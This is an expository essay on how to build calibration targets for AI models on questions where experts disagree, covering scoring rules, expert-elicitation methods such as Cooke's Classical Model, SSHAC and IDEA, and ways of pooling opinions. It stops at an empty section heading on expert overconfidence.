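# Setting calibration targets for AI on questions where experts disagree

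## Why contested questions have no ready standard for calibration

A calibration target is a probability distribution used as the standard for testing or training the uncertainty an AI model states. Most questions do not need one because testers can check the model against the answer itself. If a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude, trained on large amounts of text to write replies) gives a 90% probability that a certain river is the longest in its country, a tester can look it up. Contested empirical questions are questions of fact that have no settled answer and on which informed experts hold clearly different views, such as how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise the sea by 2100. When a model answers such a question, testers have no agreed way to tell whether its confidence is too high or too low. Risk analysts met a similar problem in the 1970s,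 when they had to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents that had hardly ever happened. The methods they developed for questioning experts are one possible source of a standard.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the things stated turn out true. Take 100 statements to which a model gives a probability of 70% each. If about 70 of them are true, the model is calibrated at that level; if only 50 are true, it is overconfident. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, write the condition as

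$$\Pr(Y = y \mid Q = q) = q(y),$$

which means that among all the cases where the predictor reports the distribution $q$, each outcome $y$ must occur as often as $q$ implies.

Calibration is a property of a set of statements. A single claim made at 70% is either true or false, and neither result shows much about calibration. Even ten such claims are few, since a perfectly calibrated model would get five or fewer of them right about one time in seven. Someone also has to mark every statement true or false before calibration can be measured. Expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, is computed from those marks. Evaluators sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight.

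Calibration alone is also a rather weak virtue. If half of all investments of some kind double in value, a predictor that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone choosing between them. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which give each forecast a number once the answer is in. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the two most familiar ones in a form where lower is better. Let $q$ be the stated probability, and let $a$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

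$$\text{Brier score: } S(q,a) = (a-q)^2$$

$$\text{Logarithmic score: } S(q,a) = -a\log q - (1-a)\log(1-q)$$

Two lines show that the Brier score is proper. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$E[S] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$\phantom{E[S]} = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. With a true probability of 0.7, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 0.9 or retreats to 0.5 expects 0.25. The logarithmic score is also proper but penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A false statement made with 99% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.98, where the worst possible is 1, and a logarithmic score of about 4.6, where there is no upper limit.

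Both rules are in everyday use on resolved questions, that is, those whose answer somebody knows or will learn in time to score the forecast. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) computed Brier scores for language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of environments for testing and training forecasting models, states that the model faces a proper scoring rule and that "overconfidence and reflexive hedging" will both worsen its score.

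### Stating uncertainty about a quantity

Many contested questions have numerical answers, and a single probability is not enough to express an expert's uncertainty about them. Experts usually state quantiles instead, which are the values below which given shares of the probability lie. They customarily give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, according to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026).

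Suppose (the figures are invented) that a glaciologist gives a 5% chance that the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 will be below 8 centimetres, a 50% chance that it will be below 30, and a 5% chance that it will exceed 110. This format allows an asymmetric range, and here the upper bound is 80 centimetres above the median while the lower bound is only 22 below it. The three estimates don't specify how the probability is distributed between them, so an analyst who needs a full curve has to make assumptions about its shape.

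Her three numbers divide the range into four intervals, which hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of her probability. Her calibration can be tested on enough quantities whose true values become known. With twenty such quantities, about one true value should fall below her 5% quantile, nine in each of the middle intervals and one above her 95% quantile. If six of the twenty fall outside her outer bounds, her ranges are too narrow. But this check also requires true values, and nobody has one for the ice sheets in 2100.

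### Two models that no score can separate

One model might give a 20% probability that the ice sheets will add more than half a metre to sea level by 2100, and another 80%. A planner deciding on the height of a sea wall would draw very different conclusions from the two forecasts. If the sea level rises by that much, the first model's Brier score will be 0.64 and the second's 0.04. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed. Neither forecast can be scored until the outcome $a$ is known, and a different scoring rule would not help, since every such rule takes the outcome as an input.

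Even waiting until 2100 to see the outcome would give only modest evidence about which model had judged the matter better, because an event with a probability of 20% still happens one time in five. Many contested questions also depend on a condition, such as a particular path of greenhouse gas emissions, and never resolve if that condition isn't met. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) separates such quantities from ordinary forecasting on these grounds. It treats them as rates that hold under stated assumptions, and any one outcome is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

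Kong and colleagues have found a method that partly makes up for missing answers. Suppose one predictor gives half of a set of investments a 10% chance of doubling and the other half a 70% chance, an average of 40%. A second predictor gives every investment a 50% chance. Because the averages differ, an observer can tell that the two predictors cannot both be calibrated without knowing how any of the investments did. If there is reason to trust the second predictor's calibration, its predictions can be used to correct the first. Kong and colleagues did this with three families of small language models, using the original version of each model as the reference for the version its developers later tuned to follow instructions. This cut expected calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks. Those benchmarks were multiple-choice tests with answer keys, which made it possible to check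 that the correction worked. The method's guarantee also requires the reference to be calibrated, or close to it. This makes the problem more tractable for contested questions, because a developer no longer needs the answer but does need a reference that there is some reason to trust.

### What developers can fall back on

The most respectable substitute is extrapolation, in which a developer measures or trains calibration on resolved questions and assumes that it carries over to contested ones. Calibration does partly carry over to new questions. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for calibrated confidence on one question-answering dataset and reduced its expected calibration error there to 0.03. On six other datasets, its error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model. But all six had known answers, and extrapolation doesn't test whether a model that can tell which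 settled facts it knows can also judge evidence that divides experts.

Another option is to reward a model for hedging on disputed topics, either by saying that opinions differ or by staying near 50%. This ignores what the experts agree on. If their probabilities for an event range from 2% to 15%, they disagree considerably, but they all consider it much less likely than 50%. Anthropic rejects this kind of hedging on grounds of honesty. Its published constitution for its model Claude describes deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as "epistemic cowardice".

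A developer can have the model copy the majority view, but that leaves out how sure each expert is and what the minority thinks. Suppose three of five experts give an event a 45% probability and the other two give it 90%. The majority considers the event less likely than not, but the average of the five probabilities is 63%. Official positions have a similar weakness, because an institution may settle on one for reasons that have little to do with probability. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude for calibrated uncertainty even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. That is reasonable, but on a contested question a tester still needs something to check the result against.

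### Expert panels from reactor safety to ice sheets

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. In an introduction to the subject, French and colleagues trace the theory back at least to the 1960s and say practical studies began in earnest in the second half of the 1980s. One forerunner was the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In this method, experts give estimates independently, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates.

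The 1975 US reactor safety study, directed by Norman Rasmussen, was the first to rely heavily on expert judgment. Its analysts had too little data to calculate some failure probabilities, so they asked experts for estimates and documented each step for others to review. The record showed that the experts disagreed widely. It also raised the questions of how to combine such estimates and how to find out whether they are any good, which the field has worked on ever since.

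A second American study, NUREG-1150, reassessed the risks of five nuclear plants and appeared in final form in 1990. Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. To answer criticism of earlier work, the study's designers chose experts for diversity of opinion, trained them to resist common biases, documented the results fully and included the experts' uncertainty in the findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also published Meyer and Booker's handbook *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1990), which treats an expert's reasoning as part of the data, along with the answer.

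The mathematician Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed a test of experts called the Classical Model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) date it to publications between 1987 and his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. They describe its distinguishing feature as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which data can count against. The data come from calibration questions, which are drawn from the experts' own field and have answers that the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not. The analyst can then use the scores on these questions to decide how much weight to give each expert.

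*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews seventeen years of applications of the method. Scientists on Montserrat have used it to assess the hazard from the island's volcano, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease contaminated food causes. In 2019 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published an elicitation on the ice sheets, with projections to 2300. But use of the method remains patchy, and French and colleagues complain that decision-makers too often consult only one expert.

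These methods do not require the experts to agree, which matters for contested questions. In another paper, Cooke and Goossens argue that scientists come to agree through the scientific method itself, and that structured judgment cannot pre-empt that process and so cannot aim for agreement. A panel may have done its work properly even if it ends with a very wide distribution.

### Using a panel as the standard

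The proposal is to put a contested question to such a panel, combine the experts' answers into a reference distribution, and use that as the calibration target for a model. If the panel's distribution gave a 25% chance to a rise of more than half a metre, the model that estimated 20% would be close to the target, while the 80% estimate would need justification. The panel could still be wrong, so the case for using it as the standard would depend on how the experts were chosen and questioned, and on how well they did on questions with known answers.

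No published study appears to have completed the whole process of setting a calibration target for AI on contested questions, though several have built parts of it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied Cooke's idea of weighting experts by their scores to panels of language models. They tested the panels on exam questions with an answer key, so they did not need to set a target.

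The earliest attempt to hold models to expert confidence came from climate science. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which mark findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They asked models to supply the labels for a test set of 300 statements. The best model got 47% right, against 25% for random guessing, and all the models rated the low- and medium-confidence statements too highly. A follow-up by the same team, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), reported 48.7% for the best model without web search. With search the figure rose to 89.3%, but the IPCC publishes its labels online, so the search may have turned up the answers. Newer models may well do better, but the labels themselves are a larger limitation. They combine the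 strength of the evidence with the degree of agreement, and "medium confidence" can't be converted into a probability. The task also tests whether a model can predict what the experts wrote, not how confident the model itself would be.

Lorenz and Fritz come closest to offering a standard. They had panels of language models repeat the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation, with the same 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and two human studies of cybersecurity risk. The models agreed with the human experts on most quantities, but Lorenz and Fritz treat such agreement only as supporting evidence. They do not automatically count disagreement with a human panel against a model, because experts are fallible. Under a calibration target based on the panel's answers, disagreement would count against the model, so whoever set the target would have to show why the panel deserved that much trust.

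## Deciding what the target should represent

Developers have to decide what to take from a panel of experts before they can show that the panel deserves to be the standard. Suppose ten glaciologists each state a probability that the ice sheets will add more than half a metre to sea level by 2100. Six say 95% and four say 10%. A developer could turn these answers into a calibration target in at least four ways, and a model that passes the test for one target may fail the test for another.

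### Four candidates

Write $p_i$ for the probability that expert $i$ gives and $n$ for the number of experts. The simplest candidate is the vote share, the fraction of experts who hold a given view. On a yes-or-no question the natural dividing line is 50%, so the share is

$$V = \frac{\text{number of experts with } p_i > 0.5}{n}$$

which is 60% here. Another candidate is a pooled probability, an average of the experts' probabilities with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

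$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i$$

Averaging the experts' probabilities with equal weights gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61%, though other pooling methods would give other figures. A developer could also keep all ten distributions separate, preferably with each expert's reasons attached.

The remaining candidate comes from earthquake engineering. In the 1980s, two large studies of the seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached very different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* set the goal of capturing the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape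 of the distribution around it, and the range marks the upper and lower limits of what the evidence can support.

To do this, a team of evaluators gathers the data, models and methods that bear on the site and hears proponents of rival models defend them in workshops. It then builds a distribution from the interpretations it finds defensible, and must drop the others. The NRC forbids giving those a token weight just to be inclusive, partly because this can distort the results in unforeseen ways. The evaluators may also build their own models, since the published ones do not always cover the full range of possibilities.

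If such a team found that the four low estimates for the ice sheets rested on a refuted model, it would drop them and report 95%. If it found the two camps' models equally well supported, it would report 52.5%, even though one camp has more members. The committee's original 1997 guidance did take the number of experts in each camp into account. Cooke and Goossens quote a passage suggesting that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, so that the result represents the wider expert community. With four experts at 20% and one at 90%, equal weights give 34%, while reducing the outlier's weight to 1/100 gives 21%.

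The first three candidates can be compared on invented panels of ten:

| Panel | Share above 50% | Pooled, equal weights | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 95%, four at 10% | 60% | 61% | 10% and 95% |
| Six at 55%, four at 10% | 60% | 37% | 10% and 55% |
| Ten at 61% | 100% | 61% | 61% and 61% |
| Five at 95%, five at 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% and 95% |
| Ten at 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% and 50% |

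The vote share and the pooled probability are nearly equal in the top row, but only by chance. In the second row, the same 60% majority goes with a pooled probability of 37% because its members are barely convinced. A model trained to report the vote share as its confidence would be badly off there. The SSHAC distribution has no column because nobody can compute it from the experts' numbers alone. Nobody can prove that a team has got it right, either. The NRC concedes that no quantitative test exists, and observes that if one did, the study would be unnecessary. Assurance comes from following the procedure and from the required approval of an independent review panel.

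### What a single number leaves out

Two experts who say 5% and 95% pool to 50%, the same as two experts who both say 50%. The difference doesn't matter to a user who must act at once on that one probability. Suppose a sea wall costs 40 million and would prevent 100 million in damage if the water rises. At 50%, the expected damage without the wall is 50 million, so the planner should build it whether or not the experts agreed.

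Whether the experts disagree or share the same uncertainty matters a good deal if the planner can wait for more research. Suppose research could show which of two disagreeing experts understands the ice correctly, and the planner thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the 5% expert is right, the planner can skip the wall and expect 5 million in damage. If the other is right, the planner builds the wall for 40 million. The average is 22.5 million, which is 17.5 million less than building the wall now, so the research is worth up to 17.5 million. If both experts say 50% for the same reasons, the same research is worth nothing because there is no disagreement to resolve. The planner can't tell these situations apart if a model reports only "50%".

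The pooled number is also hard to update. Suppose new evidence is four times as likely if the sea will rise by that much as if it won't. This evidence would raise the pooled 50% to 80%. Updating each expert's probability separately would move 5% to about 17% and 95% to about 99%, for an average of about 58%. The two methods agree only if the analyst also gives more weight to the expert who had expected such evidence, which requires having the experts' original probabilities. A developer who stores only the pooled figure would probably have to convene a new panel when new evidence arrives.

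### The argument for deferring to a panel

The usual reason for matching a model to a panel can be set out in steps:

1. Experts' views on a question are evidence about its answer.
2. A non-expert cannot tell which of the disagreeing experts is right.
3. Someone who cannot tell should adopt the probability that comes from pooling their views.

A model in the non-expert's position should therefore match the pool.

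Experts' views are evidence on fewer questions than one might think. Rae and Alexander, in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that people trust a safety analysis more when it uses experts, uses several of them, or combines their views with a formal technique, and ask whether these practices make the analysis more accurate. Cooke and Goossens consider expert judgment suitable for problems where relevant theories and measurements exist but nobody can in practice measure the quantity itself. This excludes the speed of light, which physicists have measured to everyone's satisfaction, and the proclivities of a god, on which there are no experts in the relevant sense. The toxicity of a substance to humans qualifies, because toxicologists can measure it in other species. The state of the ice sheets in 2100 also qualifies, because glaciologists can observe how glaciers are moving now.

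Even on a suitable problem, ten expert opinions may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. If six glaciologists all rely on one computer model, their agreement mostly shows that they trust the same model, and a flaw in it would mislead all six.

Philosophers have given the most attention to the claim that a non-expert cannot tell who is right, in the debate on peer disagreement. Two people are peers on a question if they are equally well informed and equally good at judging it. On the equal-weight view, someone who disagrees with a peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own. This leaves open how to combine the two opinions. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, note that the philosopher Adam Elga's version of the view lends itself to a Bayesian reading, in which the other person's opinion is data to update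 on, while David Christensen's is closer to plain averaging.

A layperson is not a peer of the glaciologists, but has reason to weight them equally until there is evidence of who is better. Martini and Sprenger list three motives for giving experts unequal weights: their opinions lie far from the group's average, they are more competent, or they are held in higher esteem. Of these, only competence bears directly on the truth. An outlier may look mistaken just because the others have all made the same error. Calibration questions are meant to measure competence, and Cooke and Goossens ask whether an expert who was overconfident and far off on them should have as much influence as one who did well. So it is too strong to assume that a layperson can't know who is better. A layperson usually can't tell which expert is right about the ice sheets, but may be able to tell which has been reliable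 on similar questions.

The premise also may not apply to an AI model, because it describes a person who cannot assess the arguments. A model that can read the papers the panel relied on and check their calculations may be better placed to judge, and its answer may sometimes be better than the panel's. But the tester is still a non-expert and, without knowing the correct answer, can't tell whether a model that disagrees has improved on the panel's view or is wrong. Deference is therefore more defensible as a rule for testers than for models. A large departure from the panel needs an explanation that the tester can have checked, and shouldn't automatically count as an error.

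The step from "cannot tell" to "adopt the pool" is the weakest. If the experts' opinions are evidence, opinions based on separate data ought to add up. Suppose two experts start from 50%, study entirely different data and each arrive at 80%. Each has found evidence that favours the event by four to one. Their combined evidence favours it by sixteen to one, which gives a probability of 94%, yet any average of 80% and 80% is 80%. Averaging is reasonable if the two studied the same data. Most panels fall somewhere between these cases, and we cannot tell where from the probabilities alone.

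Averaging can also lose what the experts agree on. Martini and Sprenger report a theorem, proved independently by Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner, that any rule that bases the group's probability for each event only on the members' probabilities for that event is a weighted average. Keith Lehrer and Wagner then showed that no such rule, except following one member, always preserves independence between events. For example, two experts might agree that rapid ice loss in Greenland and rapid ice loss in West Antarctica are independent. One gives each event a 10% chance and the other gives each 90%. Their probabilities for both happening are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. But the average probability of each event is 50%, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. The averages therefore imply a connection between the two ice sheets that both experts deny.

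The pool can still be useful, but this changes what it can represent. Cooke and Goossens distinguish three purposes for a panel. A census surveys the distribution of views in a community. Political consensus weights experts by the interests they represent. In rational consensus, which they favour, the group agrees on a method in advance and accepts its result as the group's representation of uncertainty. Members don't have to adopt the result as a personal belief, but anyone who later rejects it has to show that the method broke some condition of sound scientific practice. On this reading, the reason to defer to the pooled number is that it comes from a fair procedure with some empirical control. It is a reasonable default for someone with no better information, but it is not what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the evidence.

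### Experts with different causal models

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), David Keith objected to averaging the judgments of experts who hold different causal models (accounts of how the thing in question works). Granger Morgan, who had published a study of climate experts' judgments with Keith in 1995, raised the objection again in 2014.

In the ice-sheet example, suppose the six glaciologists at 95% believe that tall ice cliffs at the edge of Antarctica will collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone, and the four at 10% believe that the cliffs will hold. Neither account of the physics leads to the average of 61%. That figure makes sense only if there is a 60% chance that the cliffs will collapse, and the only basis for that 60% is that six of the ten glaciologists think they will. If the organizers had invited two more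 who thought the cliffs would hold, it would have been 50%. Physical evidence about ice cliffs would be a much better basis for this probability than how many experts from each side were invited.

Averaging also hides where more research is needed, which is the most useful thing the panel has found out. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to the science that is needed. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, makes a similar recommendation after finding that experts' assessments differed slightly in some cases and considerably in others. Such differences may reflect schools of thought within a field, and it can be better to analyse each school's effect on the decision separately.

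The reply is that a decision needs one distribution. The planner either builds the wall or doesn't, and cannot follow both the six experts and the four. Either choice implies a weighting of the experts, even if nobody states it. In the earlier example with two experts at 5% and 95%, building the wall is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40%, so a planner who builds it acts as if the 95% expert deserved a weight of at least 39%. Stating the weight lets others criticize an assumption they would otherwise usually miss.

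Both sides have a point, and they conflict less than it seems. An analyst can first work out the best decision under each causal model. If the experts had said 45% and 95%, both figures would favour the wall, so there would be no need to average them. Someone has to choose weights only when the models lead to different decisions, and by then it is clear what the weights are for.

A calibration target can follow the same order. The developer keeps the experts' distributions separate, along with the causal model behind each, and pools them when a test requires a single distribution. Keeping them separate also allows a more demanding test, in which the tester asks the model for the probability of a half-metre rise if the ice cliffs collapse, and again if they hold, and compares each answer with those of the experts who made that assumption. The probability of collapse becomes a separate question.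 A model that outputs 61% for no discernible reason would match the pooled target but probably fail this test. The developer can also adopt the SSHAC rule that indefensible views are left out, provided somebody records why.

### What developers ask of their models

A developer could instruct a model to follow expert consensus, follow the evidence, or present several views. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is closest to the second option, since it requires calibrated uncertainty, which rules out deferring to a consensus merely because an institution endorsed it.

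OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says the change is meant to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Another is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

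The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more specific about disputed topics. Its rules, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the latest changes and found the new document philosophically and practically similar to the old one, so OpenAI probably still wants roughly this. He also sees a widening contrast between OpenAI, whose Spec consists of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue.

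These norms imply different targets. Being truthful about one's own uncertainty means giving a single distribution, while presenting several perspectives means keeping the experts' views separate. Following the evidence is closest in spirit to the SSHAC distribution, and it can conflict with a pooled target. If the panel's pooled probability is 61% and the model's own estimate from the evidence is 85%, training the model to say 61% teaches it to report something other than its own estimate.

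Part of the conflict goes away if testers separate two questions. "What do glaciologists think?" has an answer once the panel has met, so a tester can mark the model right or wrong. The *ClimateX* test of IPCC confidence labels used this kind of question. To answer "How likely is it?", the model gives its own probability. The panel's view is then a benchmark, and the model may depart from it if it can give good reasons. A helpful reply to a user will often contain both answers, clearly labelled.

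### Separating the facts from the values

This applies only to questions of fact, and many disputes that sound factual are partly about values. For example, if a panel voted on whether a pesticide is safe in drinking water, the result would mix its members' estimates of the harm with their views on how much harm is acceptable. Three checks help separate the two.

The question put to the panel should restate the claim as something an observation could settle, even if nobody can make that observation in practice. It should specify a quantity, a population, a period and any conditions. For example, "Is it safe?" becomes "How many extra cancers per million people would result from drinking water with this concentration for a lifetime?" The question should leave out any part of the claim that can't be stated this way.

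The next question is whether the experts would still disagree if they all knew the true number. If one toxicologist expects 3 extra cases per million and another expects 300, and both would accept up to 10, learning the number would settle their dispute. If both expect 3 but only one calls the water safe, learning the number would not settle it, because they disagree about values or about what "safe" means.

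Finally, the analyst should ask each expert whether the estimate would change if the consequences of error did. A toxicologist who says 30 to be cautious, but would say 3 if a false alarm did more harm, has put a value judgment into the number. The analyst should ask for the 3 and leave caution to whoever later sets the legal limit. Appointing experts to represent different interests, as in political consensus, makes more sense at that later stage, because people with a stake in the outcome have a claim to be heard on which risks are acceptable, but not on the number of cancers.

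For the pesticide, the calibration target would be a distribution over extra cases per million. A model could state its uncertainty about that number, explain how a stricter or looser limit would change the verdict, and leave the choice of limit to the user.

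## Running the elicitation and limiting the experts' biases

Even a purely factual question can be too vague for a panel to answer. If one toxicologist imagines people drinking the water for a lifetime and another imagines ten years, their numbers will differ even if they agree about the pesticide. The organizers therefore begin by making the wording precise. They then choose and brief the experts, collect a private estimate from each, have them compare reasons, and collect a second estimate. Each step is meant to reduce particular biases, but the evidence that this works is much better for some steps than for others.

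### Turning a dispute into a question

Ambiguity is easy to overlook because experts will still give numbers in answer to a badly worded question. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date for that was 2116.

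An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation should be no later than the date when they can do every task. Instead, the respondents' date for occupations was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had produced similar gaps. In 2016 the respondents put the 50% date for full automation 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

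Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have changed how people thought about it. The answer format mattered too. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and their 50% date for machines doing every task was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. Forecasts have moved a great deal since 2023, so these dates are outdated. But a developer who had set a calibration target using one wording would have marked a model wrong for agreeing with the same experts' answers to the other.

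Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise organizers to specify the time, place, units, method of measurement and level of precision in each question. (IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".) "How much will the ice sheets raise the sea?" might become "By how many centimetres will ice lost from Greenland and Antarctica raise global mean sea level between 2000 and 2100, if the world in 2100 is 2°C warmer than before industrialization?" Without the last condition, one expert might assume deep cuts in emissions and another none, and the spread of answers would reflect their views on politics as well as on ice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, is similarly precise in defining human-level AI as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better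 than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

The guide also recommends that at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, read the draft questions. This helps, but reviewers can miss ambiguities. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 participants 14 questions about coming events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperatures. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, which seems to be why the answers to them varied widely. The organizers clarified both questions after seeing the first round of estimates.

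Experts will still disagree on a contested question after its wording is improved. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that unclear definitions explain only part of the disagreement about when AI will match humans. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions. The organizers should remove the disagreement that comes from wording, but they should not try to reduce the rest.

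### Choosing and documenting the panel

Organizers introduce selection bias when they invite the people they know, the most famous experts, or those whose views they like. *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* uses two stages to limit this. The organizers first list as many people as possible whom others regard as knowledgeable, and a committee then picks a panel from the list. The committee's criteria include publication record, experimental experience, diversity of background and balance of views.

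Reputation is a weak guide to who will give good estimates. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues found no clear difference in performance attributable to participants' backgrounds. Peer nominations were also skewed toward men. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts, but 37 men and 31 women as people with useful insight who would not usually count as experts. The guide's main criterion is therefore whether someone can understand the questions. It suggests 10 to 20 people of varied age, gender, culture and specialization, since groups seem to gain little from growing beyond 6 to 12.

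Good evidence supports using several people. The reef study randomly divided its participants into eight groups, and a group's pooled judgment was almost always better than an individual's. But the study did not compare varied groups with uniform ones. The case for variety rests mostly on the argument that people with different training are less likely to make the same mistake.

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, call the resulting errors motivational biases. They include confirmation bias, which is attending mainly to evidence that fits what one already believes, and desirability bias, overestimating the chance of outcomes one wants. Money is the most obvious stake, but a glaciologist who has spent twenty years on a theory of collapsing ice cliffs has one too. Organizers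 can ask experts to declare their interests and can invite people from rival camps, so that the experts' stakes don't all favor the same answer. These measures rest more on common sense than on testing.

The organizers should also record who declined. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took its survey. If those who answered differ from those who didn't, no later step will correct for the difference.

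### Briefing and training

Expressing knowledge in probabilities is a separate skill from knowing a field, and many experts have never had to do it. The IDEA guide recommends an opening meeting in which the organizers explain the procedure and acknowledge that some participants will be sceptical of it. It also suggests practice questions on things that resolve quickly, such as the weather or stock prices. These can show experts how often the truth falls outside their ranges, which may make them less overconfident. But Hemming and colleagues report no measured effect of such training, so organizers shouldn't assume that a morning's practice has corrected anyone's overconfidence.

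Deciding what the experts should read beforehand is harder, because two biases call for opposite remedies. Availability bias is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A glaciologist who has just watched an ice shelf break up, for example, may overestimate how often this happens. A dossier of all the evidence should help, but any figure in it can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

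Reference figures can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw example odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. The IDEA guide's compromise is to let experts do their own research for the first estimate and to hand out background material afterwards, for the discussion.

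### Collecting private first estimates

Each expert then answers alone. This keeps a senior or forceful member from setting the number that everyone else adjusts from. For a quantity, IDEA uses four questions:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

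Experts give the extremes first so that they think about what could make the value unusually low or high before they settle on a best estimate and anchor on it. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage limits too wide to be informative. Confidence must be at least 50% because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which experts seldom believe.

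Since experts choose different confidence levels, the analyst rescales their ranges to a common one. If $L$, $B$ and $U$ are the lowest, best and highest values, $C$ is the expert's confidence and $S$ is the common level, the new limits are

$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose a glaciologist gives a best estimate of 30 centimetres and a range of 10 to 80 centimetres, with 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 1.5, which gives 0 to 105 centimetres. The glaciologist sees the new range and can change it in the second round.

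Asking experts for a confidence level is useful even though the analyst later rescales it. A 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, which the guide cites, found that experts were less overconfident when they had to state their own level. The rescaling is rough. If an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, a 60% range stretched in this way to "90%" holds only about 79% of the probability, which makes the expert look somewhat overconfident. The format also doesn't specify whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or a most likely value. A calibration target needs a full distribution, so the organizers should tell the experts in advance that they will treat the best estimate as a median.

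For the probability of a single event, IDEA uses only three questions, which ask for the lowest, highest and best estimates. Hanea, McBride and colleagues concede in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the lowest and highest values have no clear meaning when an event can happen only once. They ask for these values mainly because doing so improves people's thinking about the best estimate.

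### How overconfident experts are

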